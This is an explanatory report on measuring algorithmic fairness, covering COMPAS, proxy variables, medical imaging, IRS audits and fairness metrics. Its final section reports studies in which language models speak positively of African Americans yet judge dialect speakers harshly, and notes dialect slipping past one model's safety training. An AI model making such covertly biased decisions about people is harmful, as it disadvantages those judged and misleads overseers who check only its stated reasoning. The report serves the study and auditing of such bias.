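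Suppose 1,000 members of one group apply for loans. The lender accepts 400, of whom 360 repay and 40 default. Its files contain 40 mistakes, all of them loans it should have refused. Suppose also that 480 of the 600 people it turned away would have repaid. The lender has wrongly refused 480 of 840 reliable applicants, or 57%, and none of those mistakes appears in its files. From its own records, it can work out only that the figure is between 0%, if none of the 600 would have repaid, and 63%, if all of them would have. The false positive rate in the earlier example of 100 past borrowers has the same limitation, because it covers only people the lender had already given loans to.

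The people the lender refused might not have behaved like accepted borrowers with the same recorded details. Perhaps its loan officers accepted people with short credit histories only after a reassuring phone call to their employer, and never wrote down the calls. The borrowers with short histories in the files would then be unusually reliable, and a model trained on them would be too optimistic about everyone else with a short history. Conversely, if officers in one district lent mainly to unqualified friends, the records would make the whole district look riskier than it is.

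The most direct solution is to make some decisions at random, so that the records include people the usual rule would have refused. That costs a lender money, and a court could hardly release defendants at random. D'Amour describes statistical methods by Ben-Michael and colleagues for estimating how a new system would perform when some outcomes are missing. Ben-Michael and colleagues demonstrated these methods in a criminal justice setting.

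### Arrests and offences

When a court releases people, its records usually show whether they were arrested again, not whether they reoffended. Suppose a court releases 1,000 people in each of two districts, and 300 in each district reoffend. Police patrol the first district heavily and arrest 150 of its 300 reoffenders, but they arrest only 75 in the second. The records show reoffending rates of 15% and 7.5%, so a model trained on them will rate people in the first district as twice as likely to reoffend. The model is accurate when tested against arrests, and including the district as an input improves its predictions of arrest, even though the true reoffending rate is 30% in both districts.

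False accusations skew the record further. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus et al., 2018) gives the example of police who are more likely to decide unfairly that members of minorities have broken their parole. Common fairness measures compare predictions with recorded outcomes, so a model can satisfy them and still preserve that bias. Surveys of victims and offenders can partly check arrest records, but they rarely show whether a particular person reoffended. Forecasts that send police back to the same districts can make the records still more uneven.

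### Why removing race or sex does not remove the bias

Deleting race and sex from the inputs may not remove bias, because other details can stand in for them. The health model, for example, already left out race. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) calls leaving out such inputs "fairness through unawareness".

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, 200 from group B and 800 from group A. In group B, 120 people (60%) list membership of a certain club on their applications, as do 80 people (10%) in group A. Learning that an applicant is in the club therefore raises the probability that she belongs to group B from 20% to 60% (120 of 200).

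Suppose a second feature has the same rates and is independent of the first within each group. Both features then appear on the applications of 72 people from group B (36% of 200) and 8 from group A (1% of 800), so someone with both has a 90% chance of belonging to group B. For someone with a third such feature as well, the probability would be 98%. Real features overlap, so each usually adds less, but a résumé or bank statement contains many of them. Loftus and colleagues note that an address can reveal a person's race fairly accurately, and a language model may pick up similar clues from a person's college or dialect.

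This matters even if the model never infers anyone's group. Suppose the company's past employees had the same make-up as these applicants and the two groups were equally good at the job, but managers gave good ratings to 50% of group A and only 30% of group B. The club has nothing to do with the work, but 38% of its members got good ratings, compared with 48% of other employees, because more of its members came from group B. A model trained on the ratings will score applicants lower for belonging to the club. Among employees with both features, 32% got good ratings, compared with 49% of those with neither. That 17-point difference is most of the original 20-point gap between the groups. The model will also give lower scores to members of group A who have these features.

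Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool appears to have worked in much this way. Amazon began building it in 2014, according to *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report that drew on five people familiar with the project. The team created 500 models for different jobs and locations. Each recognised some 50,000 terms from past résumés. The models learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the tool was treating men and women unequally. The tool penalised graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

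Amazon edited the models to treat the particular terms neutrally, but the models could still disadvantage women in other ways. They still had nearly all of their 50,000 terms to draw on, including some, such as "executed", that reviewers would be much less likely to suspect than "women's". Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. The report gives no figure for how much lower women scored. The tool also had faults besides bias, and often recommended unqualified people. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

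### Race in X-rays

An employer can check a résumé for suspicious words, but models can find signs of race in medical images that experts can't see. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, including chest X-rays of about 209,000 people. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which for Black patients is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen Black patient as more likely to be Black than a randomly chosen patient of another race. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model 1.0. The models achieved 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, even at hospitals whose images they had not trained on, and 0.81 on mammograms.

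The researchers then looked for an explanation. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, patients' diagnoses reached at most 0.61, and a combination of age, sex, disease and build reached 0.65. Hiding parts of the image did not isolate the signal either, and one ninth of an X-ray was usually almost as informative as the whole. Models could still predict race from images filtered so heavily that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays. A developer would therefore struggle to remove information about race from the image.

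These models had been trained to predict race, but a model can also pick up information about race when it is trained for another task. In *Reading Race* (2021), an earlier version of the study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues trained a model only to detect disease. They then replaced its last layer with a new one trained to predict race, and left the other layers unchanged. It predicted race with an AUC of 0.86, so the features it had learned for detecting disease also contained information about race.

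Human experts don't seem to share this ability. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, asked three experienced radiologists to judge race from 480 chest X-rays, and the radiologists did only slightly better than chance. A general-purpose X-ray model trained on images and their written reports identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78. On a separate set of 666 X-rays, the model detected several conditions about as accurately as radiologists, but how often it missed disease varied more between groups than it did for radiologists.

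Other kinds of medical data give mixed results. *Bias in vital signs* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) found that demographic information was still detectable in X-rays of people with the same diagnosis, though its detection methods agreed only moderately. But in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022), models predicted race less accurately from heart ultrasounds and did not perform well across hospitals. The models seemed to rely on other patient characteristics that differ between racial groups.

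A model may also contain information about race without using it much. Gichoya and colleagues suspected that recognising race contributed to gaps in diagnosis found in earlier studies, but they did not measure any new gaps. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the connection on 230,697 X-rays from one Boston hospital. They used a simple linear method to remove information about one characteristic at a time from six models, then measured how much worse the models became at finding disease.

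The models could distinguish Black patients from white patients with an average AUC of 0.83, but removing information about race lowered their diagnostic AUC by only 0.0015. Removing signs of heart failure lowered it by 0.018, twelve times as much. Diagnostic AUC differed between racial groups by an average of 0.069, and removing information about race and related heart conditions did not narrow that gap. The gap corresponded to differences in how common each finding was in each group. The method removed only part of the information about race, and a more flexible model could still identify race afterwards with an AUC of 0.91. Even so, the results are evidence against the simple explanation that X-ray models diagnose some groups less accurately because they recognise race.

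### Tax audits selected without race

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race, so it can't use race as an input when selecting returns to audit. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, nevertheless estimate that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. They studied about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for the 2014 tax year. They estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood, the same kind of inference as in the club example. The range is wide because this method is uncertain, and they checked it against self-reported race for some of the taxpayers.

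Most of the gap was among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. The IRS largely uses computers to choose which of these returns to audit. Black claimants had a higher audit rate even among people who had underreported similar amounts of tax.

To find out why, the researchers had to deal with selective labels, because ordinary audits reveal errors only on the returns the IRS chose to check. They used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers, which the IRS conducts for research. Using the data on taxpayers in this group who claimed the credit, they simulated different ways of choosing whom to audit, keeping the total number of audits the same.

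| How returns are selected | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| IRS practice, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underreporting of all tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual underreporting of all tax | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Whether Black claimants are audited more or less often than others depends on what the model is designed to find. According to government documents, the main audit programme for these claimants is meant to find people who do not qualify for credits. Elzayn and colleagues estimate that 27% of Black claimants made mistakes about which children they could claim, compared with 16% of other claimants. One likely reason is that a person who lives with a partner but is not married generally can't claim the partner's child,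 even if they help to support the child. The largest sums of unpaid tax were owed mostly by people hiding business income, who were disproportionately not Black. The researchers could not publish details of the confidential IRS model, but their simulated search for overclaimed credits produced a racial gap in audits close to the real one.

The IRS has a practical reason to look for overclaimed credits. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income cost it about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. Selecting audits by total unpaid tax instead would raise the cost of the same number of audits almost tenfold, although the researchers estimate that the additional tax detected would far exceed the added cost.

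### When a proxy carries useful information

A detail about a person may be associated with race and still matter to the decision. In Obermeyer and colleagues' data, diabetes was more common among Black patients, and a model that ignored it would have missed people who needed care. If developers removed every detail associated with a protected group, they would have little left to use. Kusner and Loftus describe the choice as removing all the data or keeping biased data.

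An employer can check whether a detail is only a proxy for group membership by testing whether it predicts the outcome within each group. In the club example, 50% of group A and 30% of group B had good ratings, and these rates were the same for club members and non-members. Club membership therefore added no information once the group was known, and the model was using it only as a substitute for being in group B. A typing test that predicted performance within each group would be much more likely to be relevant. Employers can run this check only if they know which group people belong to, and many do not.

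The check can still mislead if the outcome label is skewed. Suppose managers gave especially harsh ratings to women who mentioned a women's club. Membership would then predict low ratings even among women, although it had no connection to the quality of their work. To rule this out, the employer would need a measure of performance that did not depend on the managers' opinions, as Obermeyer and colleagues needed laboratory results. Kusner and Loftus add that different causal explanations can fit the same data, so choosing between them may require an experiment or expert knowledge of how the data arose.

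The random tax audits show how such evidence can separate the two cases. If the IRS could select claimants by their actual overclaims, it would audit Black claimants at a rate 1.08 percentage points higher than others, reflecting real differences in overclaiming. Selecting by predicted overclaims raises the gap to 1.75 points. The additional 0.67 points come from prediction errors that fall more heavily on Black claimants. Missing records may be one cause, since the birth certificates of children claimed by Black taxpayers more often lacked information about the father. Better records might shrink this second part of the gap, but the first would remain as long as the IRS prioritized overclaimed credits over other unpaid tax.

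## Why measures of fairness can disagree

Two people can have the same complete and accurate records and still disagree about whether a system is biased, because they measure different things. The best-known example is the disagreement over COMPAS, a score that many US courts consult to estimate a person's risk of reoffending.

### The dispute over COMPAS

In *Machine Bias*, a report for the news organisation ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) compared two arrests in Florida. Brisha Borden, who is Black and was 18, and a friend had taken a child's bicycle and scooter. Vernon Prater, who is white and was 41, had shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools, and had earlier served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. COMPAS rated Borden's risk of reoffending 8 out of 10 and Prater's 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was in prison for stealing electronics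 from a warehouse.

Any imperfect score will produce some pairs like this, in both directions, so the reporters also studied a larger group. They obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 for defendants in Broward County and followed 7,214 of them for two years, according to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They counted a new arrest as reoffending and treated any score above the "low" range of 1 to 4 as a flag.

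| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended (base rate) | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Flagged, among those who did not reoffend (false positive rate) | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Not flagged, among those who reoffended (false negative rate) | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Reoffended, among those flagged | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

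Angwin and colleagues concluded from COMPAS's error rates that it was biased against Black people. It wrongly flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white defendants, and it was much more likely to miss white defendants who went on to reoffend.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that flagged defendants should be equally likely to reoffend whatever their race, and that they roughly were. Of those COMPAS flagged, 41% of white defendants and 37% of Black defendants did not reoffend, so by this measure it was wrong slightly more often about white defendants.

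Raising the threshold for a flag, which some critics thought ProPublica had set too low, increased the ratio between the false positive rates. When the reporters counted only scores of 8 to 10, the rates were 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified an error in how the reporters had built their two-year dataset. The error raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, and so also affected the share of flagged people who reoffended, but it hardly changed the false positive and false negative rates.

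### Why both sets of figures could be true

Northpointe's measure is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the predicted outcome. In the earlier lending example, 15 of the 23 flagged borrowers defaulted, so the PPV was about 65%. Calibration is a similar idea applied to each score separately. A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the outcome equally often in every group, so a 7 means the same risk for a Black defendant as for a white one.

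Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race and had similar PPVs at every reasonable threshold, but had unequal error rates at all of them. She then showed that this was no coincidence. Suppose a share p of a group reoffends. The model correctly flags p × (1 − FNR) of the group, where FNR is the false negative rate, and wrongly flags (1 − p) × FPR of it, where FPR is the false positive rate. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so:

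(1 − p) × FPR = p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing both sides by 1 − p gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose a model has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
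| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged (60% of them) | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged (two for every three correct flags) | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = 17% |

Suppose a tool predicts who will reoffend in two groups of equal size. It flags the same share of reoffenders in each group, and its flags are correct equally often in both. The group with the higher reoffending rate will then have more correct flags, and therefore more wrong ones. It also has fewer people who do not reoffend, so a larger share of them are wrongly flagged.

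The identity also gives a rough estimate of how much of the 21-point gap in false positive rates in Broward County came from base rates. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and FNR for white defendants as for Black defendants, the white false positive rate would have been 27%, far below the 45% for Black defendants. Most of the gap therefore follows from the difference in recorded reoffending. The rest arose because COMPAS flagged a smaller share of the white defendants who reoffended, which the difference in base rates did not require.

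A court could equalise the false positive rates only by giving up something else. Chouldechova calculated that with equal false positive rates and a PPV of 59% for both races, COMPAS would miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended, instead of 28%. She thought it might be better in some cases to let the PPVs differ, for example by using a different threshold for each group. Equalising the rates this way does not always help anyone. In a worked example with base rates of 50% and 30%, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) equalises false positive rates by lowering the threshold for the group with the lower base rate, which wrongly flags more people in that group and benefits nobody in the other.

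### What the impossibility theorem rules out

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result about scores that does not depend on any threshold. They showed that a score can meet three conditions at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. The score must be calibrated within each group, people who have the outcome must get the same average score in every group, and people who do not have the outcome must also get the same average score in every group.

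The proof is short. If 100 people have a calibrated score of 0.30, their scores add up to 30, and 30 of them reoffend. The same holds at every score, so a group's average score equals its base rate. Let x be the average score of people who do not reoffend and y the average score of people who do. With base rates of 50% and 30%, the two groups require:

0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5

0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so everyone who reoffends scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and other solutions would exist. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that a score can come close to meeting all the conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

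The proof does not show that fairness is impossible, though people often summarise it that way. Kleinberg and colleagues did not say which condition matters most, and they did not judge COMPAS. A score can still have equal error rates if it isn't required to be calibrated. Equal base rates make it possible to meet all the conditions but don't guarantee it. The proof applies to risk estimates made by judges as well as by computers.

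The theorem also leaves open how large the gaps must be. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, answer this for any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole. They add up the gaps in calibration and in average scores, with weights for how many people each gap affects, and prove that the total equals:

mean squared error × (the group's share of people with the outcome − its share of people without it)

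Among the Black and white defendants in Broward County, Black defendants made up 66% of those who reoffended and 55% of those who did not, so the second factor is about 0.12. A developer can't change that number, but can reduce the error. Changing a score without changing its accuracy only moves the gap from one measure to another, and making it less accurate increases the total. But gaps in opposite directions cancel out in the total, so a small total can hide large gaps.

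These results all treat base rates as fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) considers people who change their behaviour in response to the decision rule, and proves that some rule can then achieve both equal error rates and equal PPVs. The proof shows only that such a rule exists, so a court would still have to find it.

### Unequal error rates under a single threshold

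Groups can have different error rates even when the same standard applies to all of them, and the difference can look like evidence of a double standard. Suppose a court estimates every defendant's risk of reoffending exactly and detains everyone whose risk is above 25%. Each group has 1,000 defendants, and each defendant's risk is either 10% or 50%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Released (10% risk) | 500 | 800 |
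| Detained (50% risk) | 500 | 200 |
| Base rate | 30% | 18% |
| False positive rate | 250 of 700 (36%) | 100 of 820 (12%) |
| False negative rate | 50 of 300 (17%) | 80 of 180 (44%) |

The court treats people with the same risk identically, and half of those it detains in each group would have reoffended. Yet among people who would not have reoffended, it detains three times as large a share of group A as of the other group, because more of group A is well above the threshold. Economists call this problem infra-marginality. To find out whether a court applies one standard, we would need to look at people at the margin, right next to the threshold, but an error rate averages over everyone, including people far from it.

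Success rates can mislead in the same way. Suppose a lender accepts anyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying. If most accepted applicants in one group have a 98% chance and most in another have an 82% chance, the first group will repay more often, which makes it look as though the lender set a higher threshold for that group. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) used 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina to show that comparing success rates can mislead in practice. They developed a test that estimates each group's threshold and its spread of risks together.

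In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) examined how to equalise false positive rates in Broward County, where police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. Starting from a single detention threshold of 25% risk, they calculated that the optimal thresholds for equalising the rates would be 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. The court would then detain a white defendant with a 20% risk and release a Black defendant with a 30% risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that this could harm both groups, since much of the resulting violence would fall on Black communities.

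They also point out that a group's false positive rate can improve while the group is treated worse. In the example above, suppose police start arresting people in group A for minor drug offences, which brings in another 300 defendants, each with a 10% risk of reoffending. The court releases them all, and 270 do not reoffend. Group A's false positive rate falls from 36% to 26% (250 of 970), although the court still detains the same 250 people unnecessarily and the police have arrested 300 more people.

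People's judgments of fairness may also depend on why groups differ. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked participants to rate hypothetical cancer-detection models. In one question, a model trained only on "Race A" was 88% accurate and one trained only on "Race B" was 78% accurate. Participants then rated three combined models. The first was 88% accurate for both races, the second was 83% accurate for both, and the third was 88% accurate for one race and 78% for the other.

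When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred a combined model that was equally accurate for both races. When the separate models' accuracy differed by ten points, participants gave the highest average rating to the combined model that kept the difference. They rated it clearly above the model that set both races at the midpoint, and less clearly above the one that raised both to the higher figure, even though that model would have helped Race B without making predictions less accurate for Race A. The preference for keeping the difference was weaker when the race with better results also had more training data, perhaps because participants then blamed the difference on the data.

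This is limited evidence about how the public would judge a court. Tong and colleagues showed participants accuracy figures instead of base rates because they thought base rates would be confusing. They recruited mostly people with technical backgrounds, and kept only 85 of the 380 who started the survey.

### Which differences count as discrimination

Corbett-Davies and Goel conclude that decision-makers should estimate each person's risk as accurately as they can and then apply one threshold to everyone. On this view, unequal error rates reflect the groups' risks more than the quality of the decisions. Because of infra-marginality, a gap in error rates can't prove a double standard by itself. But a double standard could also cause such a gap, because a court that used a lower threshold for one group would raise that group's false positive rate.

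Calibration doesn't guarantee fairness either. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants only by neighbourhood. If Black and white residents of each neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated by race, yet the bank will refuse reliable Black applicants who live in high-risk areas. COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race but not by sex. Among defendants who scored 7, fewer than 50% of the women reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an argument by Hu that any imperfect score will be miscalibrated for some group.

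Philosophers disagree about whether calibration is necessary for fairness. Hedden argues that it is, because using a score that means different things for different groups treats people differently according to their group. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, replies that in ordinary hiring we do not regard a lack of calibration as unfair bias. Babic and Johnson King focus on the ratio of false positives to false negatives, as a sign of whether a decision-maker cares equally about each group. In Broward County that ratio was 1.5 for Black defendants and 0.8 for white defendants. But the ratio has the same weakness as the error rates, because it can differ between groups even when both are held to the same threshold. In the court example, it is 5.0 for group A and 1.25 for group B.

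A more basic objection is that the recorded base rates may not reflect how often people in each group offend. Chouldechova notes that US police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes in 2015. If police catch offenders in one group more often, as in the earlier example of two districts, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and the mathematical argument used to excuse unequal error rates becomes weaker or fails. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that this is a serious problem and prefer to predict arrests for violent crimes, which they consider less prone to it.

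Even accurate base rates can result from injustice. Corbett-Davies and Goel agree that past discrimination contributed to the differences in reoffending, but argue that this does not make an estimate of someone's present risk inaccurate. That is true, but it doesn't settle who should bear the model's mistakes. Chouldechova considers a court that jails everyone it flags and nobody else. With the Broward figures, among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would be 1.9 times as likely as white defendants to go to jail. The cause of the gap does not lessen the burden on them. A false positive rate is therefore a reasonable measure of who bears the mistakes, even though it is a poor test of whether the court applied a double standard. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2026) doubts that any such statistic is closely related to what eventually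 happens to people.

### Reporting only the favourable measure

Because the measures can conflict, a company that wants its model to look fair can calculate several and publish only the most favorable result. *Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) demonstrates this with a model that used US survey data to predict how much medical care people would use. Of twelve fairness measures, eight indicated bias against Black people and four against white people, so someone could have supported either claim with real results from the same model.

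A company can also choose which groups to test. In the same data, the model recognised heavy users of care at rates that differed by 12 percentage points between racial groups. This gap was statistically significant on its own, but not after a correction for testing all 134 yes-or-no traits in the data. A company could abuse this correction by testing more traits that nobody had asked about, until a racial gap was no longer statistically significant.

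Meding and Hagendorff do not accuse either side in the COMPAS dispute of doing this. But if only Northpointe's figures had been available, readers would have learned, correctly, that 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended, and could not have worked out that the false positive rates were 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants.

Requiring a longer list of measures would make it harder for an unfair model to look fair, but would not guarantee fairness. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that whenever two groups' data differ, a model can pass any finite list of tests and still fail another one. But their definition of unfairness is very broad. It covers any detectable difference between the groups, so a clinic that invites more older people for bone scans would also fail some tests.

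Meding and Hagendorff recommend that developers choose and justify their measures and groups before they see the results, and report the uncertainty of each figure. Developers could also help by publishing the number of correct and incorrect predictions among flagged and unflagged people in each group. Those four counts are enough to calculate the group's base rate, PPV and both error rates. ProPublica published its counts and its data, which allowed Chouldechova to check the claims of both sides.

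## Bias that language models do not state

When a language model explains a decision, it generates the explanation in the same way as any other text, and it may leave out something that changed the decision. An employer who uses a model to screen applicants can ask why it rejected somebody and search the answer for any mention of race or sex. This check is quicker than calculating error rates, for which ProPublica needed two years of arrest records in the case of COMPAS, but it can miss bias that the model does not state.

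### Why a model can reject prejudice and still decide with bias

Developers train a language model to predict the next word in text, much of it from the web. That text contains open racism as well as subtler prejudice, such as parodies of the way some Black Americans speak. Developers filter out some of the worst material, then train the model on people's ratings of its answers, a step known as human feedback. People give low ratings to insults about racial groups, so the model learns not to produce them.

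Biased decisions are much harder to rate. If the model recommends a secretarial job to a Black applicant, the answer looks reasonable to the rater. To notice a bias, the rater would have to know what the model recommends to a white applicant with the same qualifications. The rejected call-centre applicant also had no such comparison.

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested what bias remains after this training. The researchers gave 12 versions of five language models short texts in African American English (AAE), a dialect that many Black Americans speak, and in standard American English. In one set of 2,019 pairs, the two texts in each pair had the same meaning. For example, a text that began "I be so happy when I wake up" in AAE began "I am so happy" in the standard version. The prompts never mentioned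 race. The researchers measured how likely each model was to describe the writer with words such as "intelligent" or "lazy".

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models trained with human feedback, associated African Americans with only positive adjectives when the prompt named the group, but associated speakers of African American English with only negative ones. The researchers also compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, an earlier model trained without human feedback. They scored the adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

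| Average score of the adjectives | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| For African Americans, when the prompt names them | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| For writers of AAE, when the prompt does not mention race | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The change in the top row is large, but the change in the bottom row is not statistically significant. Larger models also showed less prejudice when the prompt named the group, but more when the prompt indicated the group only through dialect. A developer who tested models only with direct questions about race would have seen steady improvement.

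Dialect also changed the models' decisions. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a short text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in AAE and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty over life in prison 27.7% of the time for AAE and 22.8% for standard English. The models also matched AAE speakers with less prestigious jobs. Tests with Appalachian English and with texts full of errors indicated that a general bias against nonstandard writing could not explain the results. A real murder trial would involve more evidence than a tweet, so these percentages don't measure how much dialect would matter in one, but they do show that dialect can change a model's decision when nobody has mentioned race.

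### Stereotypes in a model that passes bias tests

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, found a similar contrast without using dialect. BBQ, a standard test, includes questions about people that the accompanying text does not answer. GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" for 98% of these. The researchers also adapted the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to infer people's associations from how quickly they sort words. They gave a model a list of words and told it to write one of two labels after each.

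In one typical response, GPT-4 labelled fourteen school subjects "girl" or "boy". It gave "girl" to five of the seven humanities and "boy" to five of the seven sciences. The score adds the share of "girl" labels that went to humanities to the share of "boy" labels that went to sciences, then subtracts 1:

5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43

A score of 0 means no stereotype and 1 means a complete one. On a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, GPT-4 labelled all eight pleasant words "white" and all eight unpleasant words "black", which gives a score of 1. Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found 19 of the 21 stereotypes they tested for. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* repeats the test on medical topics with some newer models and reports an average score of 0.38, with the highest scores for race.

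Sorting words does not involve a decision about anyone, and telling a model to choose between two labels may push it to look for a pattern. Bai and colleagues therefore also asked models to choose between people. For instance, a model might write profiles of a Black and a white job candidate, then recommend one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. GPT-4 more often recommended the white candidate for the executive job. These choices were less stereotyped than the word associations, but on average they still disadvantaged marginalised groups.

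Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which might give them a chance to correct a stereotype. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, ran the word test with and without this reasoning on 15 stereotypes. Claude Opus 4.1's average score fell from 0.59 to 0.18. The score for OpenAI's models fell from 0.41 to 0.13, but that comparison used two different models. The scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 hardly changed. Reasoning had no such effect on associations unrelated to social groups. For example, the word "cause" has negative associations because it often appears near words like "damage", and reasoning didn't reduce them. Reasoning therefore doesn't seem to weaken associations in general, and some models may have learned to correct their answers when the subject is a recognisable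 stereotype.

### Stating an identity and comparing people side by side

A model may respond differently when a user states their background than when the way they write reveals it. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two small models to complete sentences from Wikipedia about race, gender, religion and politics. In some prompts the user said he was Black, white or Singaporean. In others he stated no identity but wrote the request in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English.

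One of the models, Gemma, failed to complete the sentence much more often when the user said he was Black than when he said he was white. When it failed, it usually gave an evasive reply, such as a request for the full prompt, and rarely refused outright. It almost always completed the sentence when the request was in AAE. Haq and Saldías conclude that dialect bypasses safety training that reacts to explicit words. But Gemma completed the sentence about as often when the request was in standard English and the user stated no identity, so the higher completion rate may come mostly from leaving out the user's identity.

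The content of the answers also differed. When users who said they were Black or Singaporean asked about the former congressman Jesse Jackson Jr., the models were mostly vague and mentioned "legal trouble". When the request was in dialect, the models reported his conviction and time in prison. The blunter answer was also more informative, so it is not obvious which user got the worse service.

Hofmann and colleagues had models judge one text at a time, but employers often rank applicants against each other. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), three models rated the same 2,019 pairs of texts on 12 traits from 1 to 5, first with each text separately and then with both together. Two texts that each get a 3 separately might get a 4 and a 2 together, because the prompt draws attention to their differences.

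The researchers measured the gap by dividing the average difference in ratings by how much the differences varied from pair to pair. For DeepSeek-V3, the gap was about 52% larger on average when the model saw both texts together. The other two models also showed larger gaps on most traits, but further versions of Llama did not do so consistently. An audit that scores applications one at a time could therefore underestimate the bias in a system that ranks them.

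Naming the dialects often widened the gap further, whereas Hofmann and colleagues found that models were more positive when a prompt mentioned race. These results do not necessarily conflict, because Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans as people, while Kondapally and colleagues labelled the dialect of a text. A model may have learned to describe African Americans positively but still respond less favourably to the way some of them write.

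### Small gaps in simple tests and large ones in realistic tests

The most obvious remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate. In earlier experiments with short hiring prompts, telling models to ignore race and sex nearly eliminated the gaps between groups. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tests whether that result holds for more realistic hiring prompts.

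The researchers used counterfactual tests, which give a model two inputs that differ only in a signal of group membership. They took résumés from real people in information technology and changed the names to suggest a Black or white man or woman. They tried four anti-bias instructions: a brief reminder of discrimination law, a stern warning about legal consequences, a request to check for hidden assumptions, and a detailed statement of fair hiring principles.

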